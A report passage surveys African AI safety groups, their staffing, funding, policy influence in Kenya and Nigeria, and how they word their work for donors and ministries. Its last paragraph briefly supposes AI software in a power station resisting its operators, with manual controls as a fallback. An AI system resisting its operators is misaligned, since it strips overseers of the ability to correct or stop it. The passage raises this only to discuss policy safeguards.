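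The Equiano Institute started an AI governance fellowship in 2024 and invited government bodies to take part, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *The AI Governance Fellowship* (2024). ASH Nigeria's *Young African researchers working on AI* describes another Nigerian group, with six leaders, that wants to found a network of African safety hubs and see Africans well represented at an AI summit in Geneva in 2027. The group does not yet report any work with a ministry.

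| Group | Size | Money | Sign of activity in 2026 | Trace in an official text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Center on AI Governance | 13 staff | Mostly foreign governments, foundations and companies | Annual report | AU strategy thanks its chief executive |
| African Hub, Cape Town | 20 student places | Canada and the UK | Fellowship for 2026–2028 | Open |
| AI Safety Nigeria | Small team | Seeks donations online | Joint study in August | Entry in NCAIR's compilation |
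| AI Safety South Africa | Open | Cooperative AI Foundation, for the fellowship | Fellowship ended in April | Open |
| ILINA Program | Open | Open | Unconfirmed | Open |
| Equiano Institute | Open | Open | Unconfirmed | Open |
| CeRAI, IIT Madras | Open | Open | Helped found a network in February | Loss of control in India's guidelines |

### What holds the groups back

Consultations favour organisations that already have arguments prepared. Kenya's ministry set a deadline of 4 August 2026 for comments on its draft policy for AI and emerging technologies (Issaias and Khaoma, 2026, *Kenya's AI governance framework continues to take shape*). That month, the digital rights group CIPESA sent detailed recommendations asking for closer alignment with regional and international frameworks and stronger protection of fundamental rights (Kambua, 2026, *CIPESA Urges Kenya to Align and Strengthen Its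 Draft AI Policy*). An established rights group can adapt arguments it has used on earlier laws, whereas a new safety group may first have to explain what a frontier model is.

In Kenya, policymakers heard the findings of the International AI Safety Report at Daystar University in September, about five weeks after comments on the country's AI policy closed. According to iAfrica, AI safety is among the areas of expertise on the committee writing the policy. A member with that expertise could still raise the findings with the committee, so knowing that person may be more useful to a safety group than writing a long submission.

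Few voters are pressing politicians on the subject. The Global Center on AI Governance found that about two-thirds of 3,095 South Africans surveyed had a very limited grasp of what "AI" means. Some of the best-known specialists also work partly abroad. In January 2026, Adams took a post at Cambridge, where Abungu is a doctoral student. Working abroad can bring prestige and contacts with developers, but it makes it harder to visit ministries in Pretoria or Nairobi.

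Foreign funders push the groups towards different kinds of work. In a call for proposals, the American grant-maker Coefficient Giving excludes AI governance work that is unlikely to be highly relevant to global catastrophic risk. The development agencies behind AI4D want to reduce harm to marginalised people. If a Lagos group proposed to study whether local hospitals could run manually when their AI systems failed, Coefficient Giving might consider the project too local, while the development agencies might consider the danger too speculative.

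Colleagues abroad can be just as doubtful. In *The AI Safety Conversation Is Missing 1.4 Billion People*, an organiser in Ibadan who deploys AI in clinics with few resources writes that people often respond to such work with a polite pause, as if wondering whether it is really AI safety.

### Wording for ministries

The groups' language seems to change with the audience. On Manifund, AI Safety Nigeria describes Africa as neglected in "global AI risk reduction", a phrase for donors who worry about catastrophe. In the government's compilation, the same group is described as building capacity for "safe, ethical, and responsible AI". A Nigerian ministry already uses those words, though NCAIR's editors may have chosen them for the compilation.

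Similarly, the Cape Town hub's backers tied its work to the AU principle of "Peace and Prosperity" in an account of the launch, and the UCT AI Initiative introduces it as a project on AI risks that fall hardest on marginalised groups. This framing may not be tactical, since Segun and colleagues argue for a broad meaning of safety on its merits. AI4D also says that the hub will work on technical ways to make AI systems operate reliably and safely, a description that could cover loss of control but does not mention it.

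Speakers at the roundtable summarized by Digital Watch wanted governments to put safety benchmarks into their purchasing rules, keep humans involved, avoid relying on a single supplier and maintain alternatives, "including analog options". A procurement officer can do all of that without having an opinion on runaway AI, and a manual control in a power station would work whether the software had crashed or was resisting its operators. But an official who bought the manual control only to guard against crashes may remove it once the software stops crashing.
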